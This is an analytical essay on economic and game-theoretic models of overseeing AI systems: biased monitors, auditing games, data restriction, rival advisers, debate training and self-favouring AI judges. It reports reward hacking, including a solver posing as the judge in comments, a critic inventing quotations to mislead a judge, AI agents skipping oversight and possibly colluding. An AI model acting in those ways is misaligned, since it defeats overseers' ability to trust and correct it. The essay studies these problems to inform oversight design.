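Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, found that reforms that increase central-bank independence slow the growth of money relative to output. The effect was larger in countries with public debt above 90% of GDP than in those with debt below 60%. They think this is because a government that can't get its central bank to print money has more reason to keep its budget in order. That may be right, but they measured money growth, not government borrowing, so the link to budgets is their interpretation.

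Schreger and colleagues mention more direct evidence from Fatás and Rose, who found in 2001 that countries with a currency board had healthier public finances. A currency board must back the money it issues with foreign currency, so it can't help the government at all. In the theory, a currency board resembles an extremely strict central bank, and Schreger and colleagues' model also predicts that more strictness lowers borrowing near that extreme. But a government that accepts a currency board has probably already decided to control its budget, and the finding is weak evidence about ordinary central banks.

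Who moves first is even harder to learn from the data. In Adam and Billi's model, making the bank fully strict lowers public spending if the government moves first and raises it otherwise. A researcher could in principle infer the order from how spending changes after a reform, but countries often adopt new budget rules along with a new central-bank law, and borrowing makes the change even harder to interpret. If spending and debt rise after a reform, as they did in Greece, the government may be ignoring how the bank will respond, or it may have wanted to borrow all along and found lenders more willing. These explanations call for different overseers, but they look the same in the public accounts.

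### Delegation in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets everyone's payoffs and the order of moves. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested Fershtman and Judd's theory of owners and managers. Two firms sold the same product, and each owner chose one of two contracts for her manager. One rewarded profit alone, and the other added a bonus for sales. The managers then chose how much to produce.

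In theory both owners should choose the sales bonus, but the owners in the experiment rarely did. This wasn't a mistake, because when only one manager had the bonus, the managers didn't produce the amounts the theory predicts, and the bonus wasn't profitable for the owner who offered it.

The earlier example of two firms shows how this can happen. Skewing its manager's contract raised firm 1's profit from 16 to 18, but only because firm 2 cut its output from 4 to 3. If firm 2's manager keeps producing 4, firm 1's manager does best under his contract by producing 5.5. Firm 1 then earns only 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned if its owner had left the contract alone.

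Refusing to back off also costs firm 2 little. When firm 1 produces 5.5, firm 2 earns 10 by producing 4 and could earn only about 10.6 by cutting back. The theory assumes that firm 2 always cuts back to earn the extra 0.6, but a manager who resents being pushed around, or who hopes to teach the other firm a lesson, may well choose to give it up.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, studied bargaining using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair.

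In the experiment, proposers who acted through a delegate ended up with a larger share, probably because the other player didn't want to refuse an unfair offer when doing so would also punish a delegate who may have done nothing wrong. If so, the delegate would have helped even if he had wanted exactly what his employer wanted, whereas Schelling's representative helped because he was willing to do something that his employer wouldn't.

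## Should an AI monitor be biased against the system it watches?

Economic models of AI oversight leave out the sense of fairness seen in those bargaining experiments and assume an AI system acts as if it were pursuing a fixed aim as well as it can. Bergemann and colleagues say this assumption needn't describe anything inside the system, because "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent choices.

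In one of their models, a weaker AI monitors a strong AI system that a human doesn't fully trust. The human is the principal, the strong system is the agent and the monitor is the overseer. Suppose, for example, that the system decides what share of a client's savings to put into the stock market. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the strong system can work it out. The client prefers exactly θ, the system prefers θ + *b* and the monitor prefers θ + *w*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual share and the one it prefers.

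The human first decides how much power the monitor will have. The monitor then learns *b*, perhaps by reading the system's written reasoning, and sets the terms. The system sees the terms and θ, then acts. The monitor therefore moves before the system, like a finance ministry that fixes its cuts before departments send in their requests.

### Approving, restricting or rewarding

In this example, the system has *b* = 0.3 and the monitor shares the client's aims, so *w* = 0. In the model, the monitor has one of three powers.

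A monitor with the weakest power can only approve the system or impose a fixed share of one half. If it approves, the system invests 0.3 too much every time and the client loses 0.3² = 0.09. The fixed share doesn't vary with θ, but its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the monitor imposes the fixed share.

It would approve a system with *b* = 0.2, which loses the client only 0.04. That system's aims are wrong, but its knowledge of θ helps the client more than its bias hurts. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) make the same point more generally in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They find that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but trusting it with a particular kind of decision can be sensible even when its aims differ a good deal from yours.

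A monitor with more power can choose which actions to permit. Its best choice for *b* = 0.3 is to cap the share at 0.7. When θ is below 0.4, the cap doesn't bind and the system still invests 0.3 too much. When θ is above 0.4, the system invests 0.7, which ranges from 0.3 too much to 0.3 too little, so these errors cancel on average. The client's loss falls to 0.054.

The monitor has the most power when it designs the system's reward. It can subtract 0.6 from that reward for each unit invested. The system then does best by investing exactly θ, so the client loses nothing. This penalty works like the one in Walsh's contract for central bankers.

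Bergemann and colleagues compare each power to something AI developers already do. Approval resembles using a trusted model to decide when to switch away from an untrusted one, permitted sets resemble limits on which software tools a system may use, and reward design resembles using one model's judgements to train another.

### How much power should a flawed monitor have?

A monitor may have a bias of its own, and it will use any power it has to get θ + *w* instead of θ. The paper works out the client's loss under each power. Writing *d* for *b* − *w*, the loss is:

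- approval: *b*² if *d*² ≤ 1/12 + *w*², and 1/12 otherwise
- permitted sets: *d*² − (4/3)|*d*|³ + 2*wd*(1 − 2|*d*|) + *w*² if |*d*| is below ½, and 1/12 + *w*² otherwise
- reward design: *w*²

With reward design, the monitor's bias replaces the system's own bias in the result. This helps the client only if the monitor's bias is smaller.

In the paper's numerical example, the system has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and no bias otherwise, and the monitor has *w* = 0.1.

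| Monitor's power | Client's loss if the system has no bias | Client's loss if *b* = 0.3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090*p* |
| Permitted sets | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.003 + 0.061*p* |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving this monitor more power makes an unbiased system worse. With approval, the monitor lets the system act freely, which is best for the client. With permitted sets, it forbids any share below 0.2, because it is biased toward the client holding more shares than she should. With reward design, it rewards the system for investing 0.1 too much.

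The monitor's interference helps when the system is biased, so the client should accept it only when bias is likely enough. Under the exact formulas, approval is best when *p* is below about 0.09, permitted sets are best between about 0.09 and 0.12, and reward design is best above about 0.12.

These cut-offs are surprisingly low. A one-in-eight chance that the system is biased is enough to justify handing over the reward to a monitor a third as biased. But the monitor in this model always diagnoses the system correctly, which makes its power look safer than it probably is.

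The client should also give the monitor less power as the monitor's own bias grows. If *p* is 0.05, then under the formulas reward design is best when *w* is below about 0.058, permitted sets are best when *w* is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and approval is best when *w* is higher.

### Leaning against the system

Bergemann and colleagues treat *w* as a flaw the human must accept. They don't ask what value she would choose if she could, but their formulas imply an answer. Suppose the system has *b* = 0.3 and the monitor can choose permitted sets.

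| Monitor's bias | Highest share it permits | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (leans the same way as the system) | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| 0 (ally) | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| −0.1 (leans against the system) | 0.5 | 0.069 |

The monitor biased against the system is the worst of the three. Its cap of 0.5 prevents some overinvestment, but it also stops the system from investing enough whenever θ is high.

With reward design, the client loses 0.01 if the monitor's bias is 0.1 or −0.1, and nothing if the monitor is an ally. With approval, a monitor with a bias of −0.1 does no harm when the system's bias *b* is 0.3, because an ally would refuse that system too. But the monitor would also refuse a system with *b* = 0.25, which an ally would accept, and the client would lose 0.083 instead of 0.063.

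Whatever the system's bias is, all monitors with the same power choose from the same list of terms. A monitor with *w* = 0 picks the terms the client would pick herself, so no other monitor with that power can do better for her. This is the ally principle, which also applied to the finance ministry that acted first.

The result would still hold if the monitor were unsure of *b*, as long as the client would have been equally unsure in its place. The model assumes that the monitor learns *b* without effort. If finding out *b* took effort that the monitor would rather avoid, the result might fail, because a monitor as zealous as the agency that studied the chemical might then look harder at a system's reasoning.

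### Making the monitor's bias harmless

Bergemann and colleagues show that a human who can't find an unbiased monitor can instead write a menu of reward schedules from which even a biased monitor will pick the one she wants. She only needs to know that the monitor's bias is no larger than some limit.

Each schedule on the menu is meant for one possible value of the system's bias, so choosing a schedule amounts to reporting that value. The schedule for a reported bias of 0.3 charges the system 0.6 per unit invested, as before. If the report is true, the system invests exactly θ.

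A monitor with *w* = 0.1 would like to report 0.2 instead. The charge would then be slightly too small, and the system would invest θ + 0.1, as the monitor wants. To deter this, every schedule on the menu also permits two extreme actions, such as a share of 1.8 (borrowing heavily to buy stocks) and a share of −0.8 (betting against the market). It forbids all other shares outside the range from 0 to 1.

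The rewards for the extreme actions make them barely unattractive to a system whose bias the monitor has reported correctly. If the monitor reports 0.2 when the truth is 0.3, the system prefers to put more than all of the client's savings in stocks whenever θ is above 0.9, and it then jumps to 1.8.

| Monitor's report when *b* = 0.3 | What the system does | Monitor's loss | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
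| 0.3 | Invests θ | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Invests θ + 0.1 if θ is below 0.9, and 1.8 otherwise | 0.056 | 0.081 |

The jump would be even worse for the monitor than the client's modest portfolio, so it reports the truth. If it had a bias in the other direction and overstated *b*, the system would sometimes jump to −0.8. If the monitor's bias could be larger, the jump must be more extreme to deter a false report. The upper extreme must be above about 1.56 if the bias could be as large as 0.1, and above about 2.62 if it could be 0.5.

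This approach depends heavily on the monitor's accuracy, even though it seems to solve the problem of bias. Suppose an unbiased monitor makes an honest mistake and reports 0.2. The trap is triggered by mistakes as well as lies, so the client loses 0.081, almost as much as if she had refused the system altogether. Under ordinary reward design, she would lose 0.01 from the same mistake.

The human must also leave some terrible actions open, and even attach a reward to them, confident that nobody will take them, which is awkward for a safety measure. The scheme also assumes that the system responds exactly as the formulas predict, and that the human can set rewards of any size without giving up anything herself.

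### When the monitor checks finished work

The monitor discussed so far sets the terms in advance. Many real monitors instead review what a system has done or is about to do, then decide whether to allow it. The model's approval power fits these monitors imperfectly, because in the model the monitor approves the system before seeing any action.

The earlier results on timing suggest how to sort the common arrangements.

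| What the monitor does | Order of moves | Best monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sets permissions or rewards before the system starts | First | Ally |
| Chooses how much to audit without knowing how the system has behaved | Alongside | Strict if auditing makes the system behave better, lenient if it makes the system evade harder |
| Reads each action and can undo it | Last | Strict, within limits |

No published economic model seems to cover an AI monitor that sees each finished action and that a human has deliberately biased. The argument for strictness in the last row therefore rests on older models of human overseers. A small change to the investment example shows how that argument would apply to an AI monitor.

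If the system invests first, the monitor sees both the investment and the right share, and it can sell or buy stocks to reach the share it prefers. The client loses 0.04 in fees and disruption with each correction.

An allied monitor corrects an error only if the squared error is more than 0.04, so it lets through any investment within 0.2 of the right share, θ. A system with *b* = 0.3 exploits this by investing 0.2 too much. If the monitor's target is instead 0.2 below θ, the highest investment it lets through is θ, so the system invests exactly that. In Jo's model, an agency head with opposed views has the same effect on a civil servant's draft.

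| Monitor | Client's loss if the system wants 0.3 too much | Client's loss if it wants 0.3 too little |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wants a share 0.2 lower than the client does | 0 | 0.09 |
| Counts fees and disruption at a quarter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ignores fees and disruption | 0 | 0 |

A bias against the system, which only did harm when the monitor moved first, can now give a perfect result. But the arrangement in the second row works only if the human knows which way the system is biased. If she guesses wrong, her monitor tolerates the error it was supposed to prevent. This matters more for AI than for budgets, because everyone knows that spending departments want more money, but developers may have little idea which way a new system's aims are off.

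A monitor that is more willing to correct errors in either direction doesn't need that knowledge. This suggests skewing how much weight a monitor gives to the downsides of interfering, but not its judgment of the right action.

The monitor in this example can recognise the right share once the system has acted, although it couldn't have worked it out beforehand. Checking is often easier than doing, but a weak monitor will make mistakes. Suppose it relies on an estimate of the right share that is always off by 0.1, equally often too high and too low. A monitor that ignores fees then replaces the system's choice with its own wrong guess, and the client can lose up to 0.05 even if the system did nothing wrong. If the monitor is an ally, the biased system stays within 0.1 of the right share to be sure of avoiding correction, and the client loses only 0.01.

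A strict monitor can also overload its human reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies software that passes a coding agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. Reviewers who get too many requests become tired and less reliable, and the study finds that safety is highest when the software escalates some but not all of the actions. Reviewers also agreed only moderately about what was risky when several of them labelled the same 125 actions.

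### A monitor that must decide whether to look

Checking every answer takes a lot of resources, so a monitor may have to choose which ones to examine. It acts after the system, but it can't tell a good answer from a bad one until it checks, so in effect the two act at the same time. *Governing AI Forgetting (2026)* makes this explicit in a model of whether AI companies delete data that they must forget. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete while an auditor chooses how hard to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first.

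The closest model to a skewed AI monitor is in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies a "solver" that gains from passing off a bad answer as a good one and an "auditor" that decides whether to check. If the auditor always checked, the solver would never cheat. But then checking would be a waste, so the auditor would stop, and the solver would start to cheat. In the only equilibrium, both randomise.

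In that equilibrium, each side's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent. If the auditor gets *R* for catching a bad answer, pays *c* for each audit and loses a further *f* for auditing a good answer, the share of good answers is

(*R* − *c*)/(*R* + *f*).

The solver's rewards determine only how often the auditor checks, and they don't appear in this formula. The audit rate is the solver's gain from cheating divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches.

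Some invented numbers show what this means for skew. Suppose a human loses 3 from every bad answer that goes uncaught, 1 from every audit, and another 1 if the audited answer was good, so an auditor that shares her aims has *R* = 3, *c* = 1 and *f* = 1. The solver gains 1 by cheating and would lose 4 if caught, so the auditor audits a quarter of its answers.

| Auditor | Good answers | Answers audited | Human's average loss |
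|---|---|---|---|
| Ally (*R* = 3) | 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Strict (*R* = 7) | 75% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Stricter (*R* = 19) | 90% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Ignores the costs of auditing | 100% | 25% to 100% | 0.5 to 2.0 |

A strict auditor is better for the human than an ally, even though it doesn't check more often. It is more willing to check, so the solver has to cheat less before the auditor will leave any answers unchecked. Strictness helps here because, as with the polluting factory, the agent misbehaves less when the overseer is more willing to check. But an auditor that ignores the resources checking uses may keep checking everything after the solver has stopped cheating, which would be worse for the human than an ally.

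Punishing the solver more, the obvious alternative, helps the human only if someone is still willing to audit. With an ally as auditor, doubling the penalty halves the auditing and leaves half of the answers bad, and the human still loses 1.5. With the auditor at *R* = 7, doubling the penalty lowers her loss from 1.0 to 0.875.

Trained systems may not settle at this equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it generally isn't stable, so they had a controller adjust both models' rewards throughout training. They tried this with two copies of a small coding model, one writing programs and the other writing tests meant to break them. With the controller, incorrect programs fell from 62% of all samples to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards.

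On a different set of problems, the rate was 57%, against 84% for the simplest fixed reward, but the solver declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall. Each method was trained only once. The controller also adjusted the rewards of both models, so the results can't show how much a stricter auditor would achieve alone.

### Skewing the auditor or tying your own hands

A human who could commit to an audit rate wouldn't need a strict auditor. If she promised to check slightly more than a quarter of the answers, the solver would always behave. But she would then be spending resources to check work she knew was good.

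*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who can't commit in advance to auditing. Her contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and herself a reason to audit, and she audits more often than she would if she could commit.

In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) consider a government that can't commit to a detailed plan for income tax audits because outsiders can't verify it. They show that the government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it lets a manager decide whom to audit and pays her according to overall audit figures. Her pay creates the bias. This seems easier to arrange for an AI monitor than for a tax official, since a developer already sets the monitor's training rewards.

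A buyer of AI work who commits to inspecting it at random may have no best contract to offer. In the model in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation (2026)*, she can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more for the work she does inspect.

Most AI systems also do many tasks, so what a monitor finds now can affect what the system is allowed to do later. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to cover this. A system that misbehaves may lose access to tools or future work, and this threat can deter misbehavior even when nobody can undo the action.

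Tian's designer commits to these consequences in advance and so doesn't need a biased monitor. A company that depends on a very capable system might find that commitment hard to keep. Once the damage is done, restoring the system's access may seem sensible, just as building the levee did on the flood plain. A monitor that cares less about the company's lost output would be more likely to carry out the threat.

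### Limiting what the system knows

Everything above needs a monitor that can read the system's aims or judge its work. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study what a human can do when she can do neither. In their model, an AI decides which patients get a treatment. It either shares the human's aims completely or wants the opposite, and she can't tell which. She can fix how many patients it treats and restrict the data it sees.

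Suppose the treatment would help 40 of 90 patients and harm the other 50. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The human weighs the worst case at five-eighths and the best case at three-eighths.

| What the human allows | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All data | 40 | +40 | −40 | −10 |
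| Data that can't single out the patients most likely to suffer harm | 15 | +15 | −5 | +2.5 |

A hostile AI with all the data can find 40 patients whom the treatment would harm. Treating fewer patients doesn't improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible harm, because each patient the human removes from the quota lowers both by the same amount. Fudenberg and Liang prove that limits on treatment numbers alone always have this weakness when the data are unrestricted.

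In the last row, an AI can still use the data to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but it can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. A friendly AI can therefore fill all 15 places with patients it will help, while a hostile one has to help at least 5.

This restriction is deliberately one-sided. When most patients wouldn't benefit, the human's default is to treat nobody, and she needs the AI only to find the exceptions. Information about who is most likely to suffer harm mainly helps a hostile AI. When most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone and the restriction reverses. If the treatment would help 50 of the 90, the same human should have the AI leave out 15 patients. She should give it data that can identify patients who are certain to suffer harm, but not any group in which more than two-thirds would benefit.

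Fudenberg and Liang also find that the AI is most worth using where the default choice is nearly a toss-up. In their example with three age groups, the treatment helps 44% of the youngest, 70% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest. As the human becomes more cautious, she should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest patients, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest.

Like a biased overseer, the lopsided restriction gives up some good outcomes to prevent worse ones. But the human applies it before the AI acts, and unlike an overseer, it can't be persuaded, bribed or worn out. The human also doesn't need to know the AI's goals, which is an advantage over using a monitor biased in a chosen direction.

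She does need to know the limits of what the data can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let her choose those limits freely and leave open how to derive them from actual data. Deriving them may be the hardest part in practice, because a capable system could combine harmless-looking details, such as a postcode and a list of prescriptions, to work out what she meant to hide.

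## Can AI systems with opposed aims offset each other's biases?

A human who can't find an unbiased monitor may still have two AI systems with opposite biases. Whether the biases cancel depends on what connects the systems, such as linked rewards, a user who chooses between them, or a judge who hears both.

### Paying two agents according to their disagreement

Bergemann and colleagues study two agents that act at the same time. Suppose a pension scheme has two funds for different groups of workers, and a different AI system manages each. The right share of stocks, θ, is the same for both funds. Both systems know θ, but the trustee doesn't. System 1 prefers θ + *b*₁ and system 2 prefers θ + *b*₂. The trustee's loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

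If *b*₁ = 0.3 and *b*₂ = −0.1, system 1 invests 0.3 too much, system 2 invests 0.1 too little, and the trustee loses 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The opposed biases don't offset each other, because neither system's objective depends on what the other does.

Penalising disagreement makes the two systems nearly agree but doesn't change their average error. If each system loses 4.5 times the square of the gap between their investments, their investments end up 0.12 and 0.08 above θ. The average error is still 0.1, the average of their biases.

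The trustee can do much better if she knows how the biases are related. Suppose she knows that *b*₂ is always −*b*₁/3, but not how large either bias is. She can then charge system 1 seven times the squared gap and system 2 twice the squared gap. System 1 invests 0.02 too much, system 2 invests 0.02 too little, and the loss falls to 0.0008.

These penalties make the gap between the investments exactly a tenth of the gap between the biases. Here system 2 invests 0.04 less than system 1, so its bias must be 0.4 lower, and the only pair that fits the known relationship is 0.3 for system 1 and −0.1 for system 2. The trustee doesn't have to work this out or know θ, because the penalties grow with the gap and so apply the right correction.

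In the general version, *b*₂ = *f*(*b*₁), where *f* is a continuous function that always decreases and passes through zero. Let *D* = *a*₂ − *a*₁ be the gap between the actions, let η be any positive number, and let *g* be the function that recovers *b*₁ from *b*₂ − *b*₁. Bergemann and colleagues choose rewards that make the agents' best replies satisfy

*a*₁ − θ = *b*₁ − *g*(*D*/η) − *D*/2

*a*₂ − θ = *b*₂ − *g*(*D*/η) − *D*/η + *D*/2.

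Subtracting one line from the other gives *D*/η = *b*₂ − *b*₁. It follows that *g*(*D*/η) equals *b*₁, and the biases drop out of both lines. The only equilibrium is

*a*₁ = θ − η(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2 and *a*₂ = θ + η(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2,

with a loss of η²(*b*₂ − *b*₁)²/2. The example has η = 0.1. A smaller η reduces the loss further, but η can't be zero, because the agents' disagreement is what reveals their biases.

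The strong assumption here is that one bias determines the other. The next table shows the trustee's loss when the true biases differ from the ones she assumed.

| True biases | No penalties | Equal penalties of 4.5 | Penalties of 7 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

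If the systems share a bias, they have little or nothing to disagree about, and the penalties can make matters worse. This is a concern for systems trained on similar data. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to link rewards when the two biases can take any values.

The scheme also depends on each system anticipating what the other will do. If each expects the other to ignore the penalties and follow its own preference, the loss is 0.030 instead of 0.0008. With η = 0.01, the penalties are about ten times larger and the equilibrium loss is almost zero, but systems that made this mistake would nearly swap positions, and the trustee's loss would be 0.09. Bergemann and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether today's AI agents reason about each other as the scheme requires.

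Collusion would also undo most of the gain. If the two systems chose their investments to maximise their combined payoff, the trustee would lose 0.020, about the same as under equal penalties.

### A choice of biased advisers

A user may benefit from opposed biases without designing any rewards. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can consult several AI advisers before making a decision. Each company that provides an adviser first fixes how the adviser will respond, as it does when it releases a trained model. The user knows how each adviser behaves and makes the best use of them.

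They give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose each patient is equally likely to need drug A or drug B, and only the advisers can tell which. A cure is worth 1 to everyone. Adviser A's company also gains 0.8 when the doctor prescribes A and loses 0.8 when she prescribes B, and the reverse is true for adviser B's company.

| Advice the doctor follows | Patients cured | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average of the two |
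|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| The right drug | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 50% | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

If only adviser A is available, it always recommends A, and the doctor has no reason to do anything else. If adviser B is also available, company B gains by making it honest, because the doctor then switches to it and company B's payoff rises from −0.3 to 1. Company A can't win her back without offering honest advice.

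The general argument is similar. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any company could switch to the advice that such an adviser would give. If none of them wants to, every company must do at least as well under the current advice as it would after switching, and so any weighted average of the companies' payoffs must be at least as high. But if one of those averages matches the user's own payoff, that average must be lower under the current advice, which is a contradiction.

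If some weighted mix of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's payoff for every decision in every situation, then in any equilibrium the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. This holds without further assumptions if she tries all the advisers and then picks one. If she consults all of them each time, the basic result also requires that an aligned adviser could teach her the best decision.

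Nobody has to know the weights, and the biases don't have to be equally strong. If company B gained or lost 2 on each prescription instead of 0.8, the doctor would still get honest advice. Competition is therefore less demanding than linked rewards, which require the trustee to know how the biases are related.

But competition can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. Suppose some patients need no drug, and each company gains 0.8 from selling its own drug but loses nothing when its rival sells one. An equal mix of the companies' payoffs now includes an extra 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug. The best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.2, so the doctor could lose up to 0.4. Similarly, a second expert who shared the department's bias didn't help the cabinet.

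Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of biased models come close to a user's views. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an "everyday person" and treated those ratings as the user's. They then created 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser. When they used real people's average film ratings as the user's views, the error was 71% lower. Simply averaging the advisers worked badly, and for films it was worse than using the best one alone. In a third test, mixes of nine language models matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model did.

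These results support the condition only loosely. The guarantee depends on the largest error in any relevant situation, but the experiments measured average squared error. A mix could therefore do well on average and still be far off on one important decision. The advisers in the first two tests were also versions of a single prompted model, not products of rival companies.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small invented markets with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped her considerably. They acknowledge, though, that equilibria in games like this are hard to compute, and that a real user may misjudge what she learns from each adviser.

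### When the AI decides whether to ask

In those models, competition pushes biased systems towards what the human wants. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, instead ask when a single AI agent will choose to accept oversight. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can correct or stop the action only if the AI asks and she is overseeing.

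Under two assumptions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human provably doesn't lose. One assumption is that the game has a *potential*, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as either side's payoff when that side alone changes its behaviour. The human's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the AI does.

The other assumption is that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. This rules out a human who benefits from being asked for its own sake. If acting instead of asking raises the AI's payoff, it raises the potential by the same amount, so the human gains at least that much.

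The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but that assumes there is no bias to offset. Suppose acting unchecked causes an expected loss of 2, and asking the human to check first causes a loss of 0.5. An AI with the human's reward would ask. An AI that counted only a fifth of the harm from acting would expect to lose 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so it would act and leave the human with the expected loss of 2.

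A stricter human would make no difference here, because she can't intervene unless the AI asks. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impossible or too expensive. They also prove a weaker result for cases where the two sides' payoffs never differ by more than δ. If the AI gains more than 2δ by acting, the human gains too. In the example, δ is 1.6 and the AI gains only 0.1, so this result does not rule out a loss for the human.

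The game was tested on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. Separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human, and both received the same reward. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when they have the same aim, but not whether the arrangement would restrain an AI with different aims or how a real person would behave as the overseer.

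### Training a critic to object

Debate training is closer to appointing a deliberately biased overseer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right without access to the correct answers, and its verdicts set the reward.

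When a solver worked alone, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior known as *reward hacking*. It started adding comments in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its answers. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a critic attacked each answer before the judge voted on it eight times. The solver's and critic's rewards were their shares of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The critic therefore gained when the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one, which deliberately made its aims different from the developer's.

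Adding the critic raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers instead gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also needed limits. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. A critic with the opposite bias therefore helps only if the judge can avoid being misled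 by it.

The experiment also shows that training can easily override a bias set by instruction. Some critics were told to confirm correct answers, but by late in training they rarely did. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers. A developer who wants a lasting bias should therefore build it into the reward. Kenton and colleagues didn't test aims that a model had acquired in earlier training, which might be harder to change.

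The solver and the critic learned to respond to each other. Later versions of the solver did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, after which both stabilized without obvious cycles. But each had learned from many rounds of rewards, which is different from foreseeing how an unfamiliar overseer will react. In early trials, using a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained worked no better than using no critic.

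Other evidence on debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate without training, and its results fit the idea that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These benefits may be harder to achieve on questions of policy or ethics, where a judge can't check a persuasive argument by working out the answer.

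### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

The solver and critic had little to gain from colluding, because their shares of the judge's votes always added up to 1. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether the two would collude if both could benefit. But even without collusion, a judge may favour the system it checks just because the two are similar.

Many researchers have found that language models prefer their own answers. This preference is partly legitimate, since a good model's answers are often better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out another explanation. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard to judge answers to that question, so it may choose its own bad answer by chance.

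One study replaced a judge's bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model and checked whether the judge favoured its own more. On one set of open-ended requests, a small Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers with a probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than for other models' inferior answers. When the study repeated four earlier ones, about half of the biases they had reported were no longer statistically significant.

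Some models were still biased, however. In the same test, the bias was about zero for the three smallest Qwen models but 11.9 points for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, and 22.9 points for one Gemma model. If larger models are more biased, that would be a problem, because developers may want to use their strongest models as judges. But results from one family of older models can't establish that bias grows with size.

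*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical AI judge it tested ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken this bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so concealing authorship is unlikely to solve the problem.

This comparison doesn't show that the judges recognised or favoured their own work. A model that has learned a false medical claim will include it in its answer and then approve the answer for the same reason. This is as bad for oversight as favouritism. It could also happen between different models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

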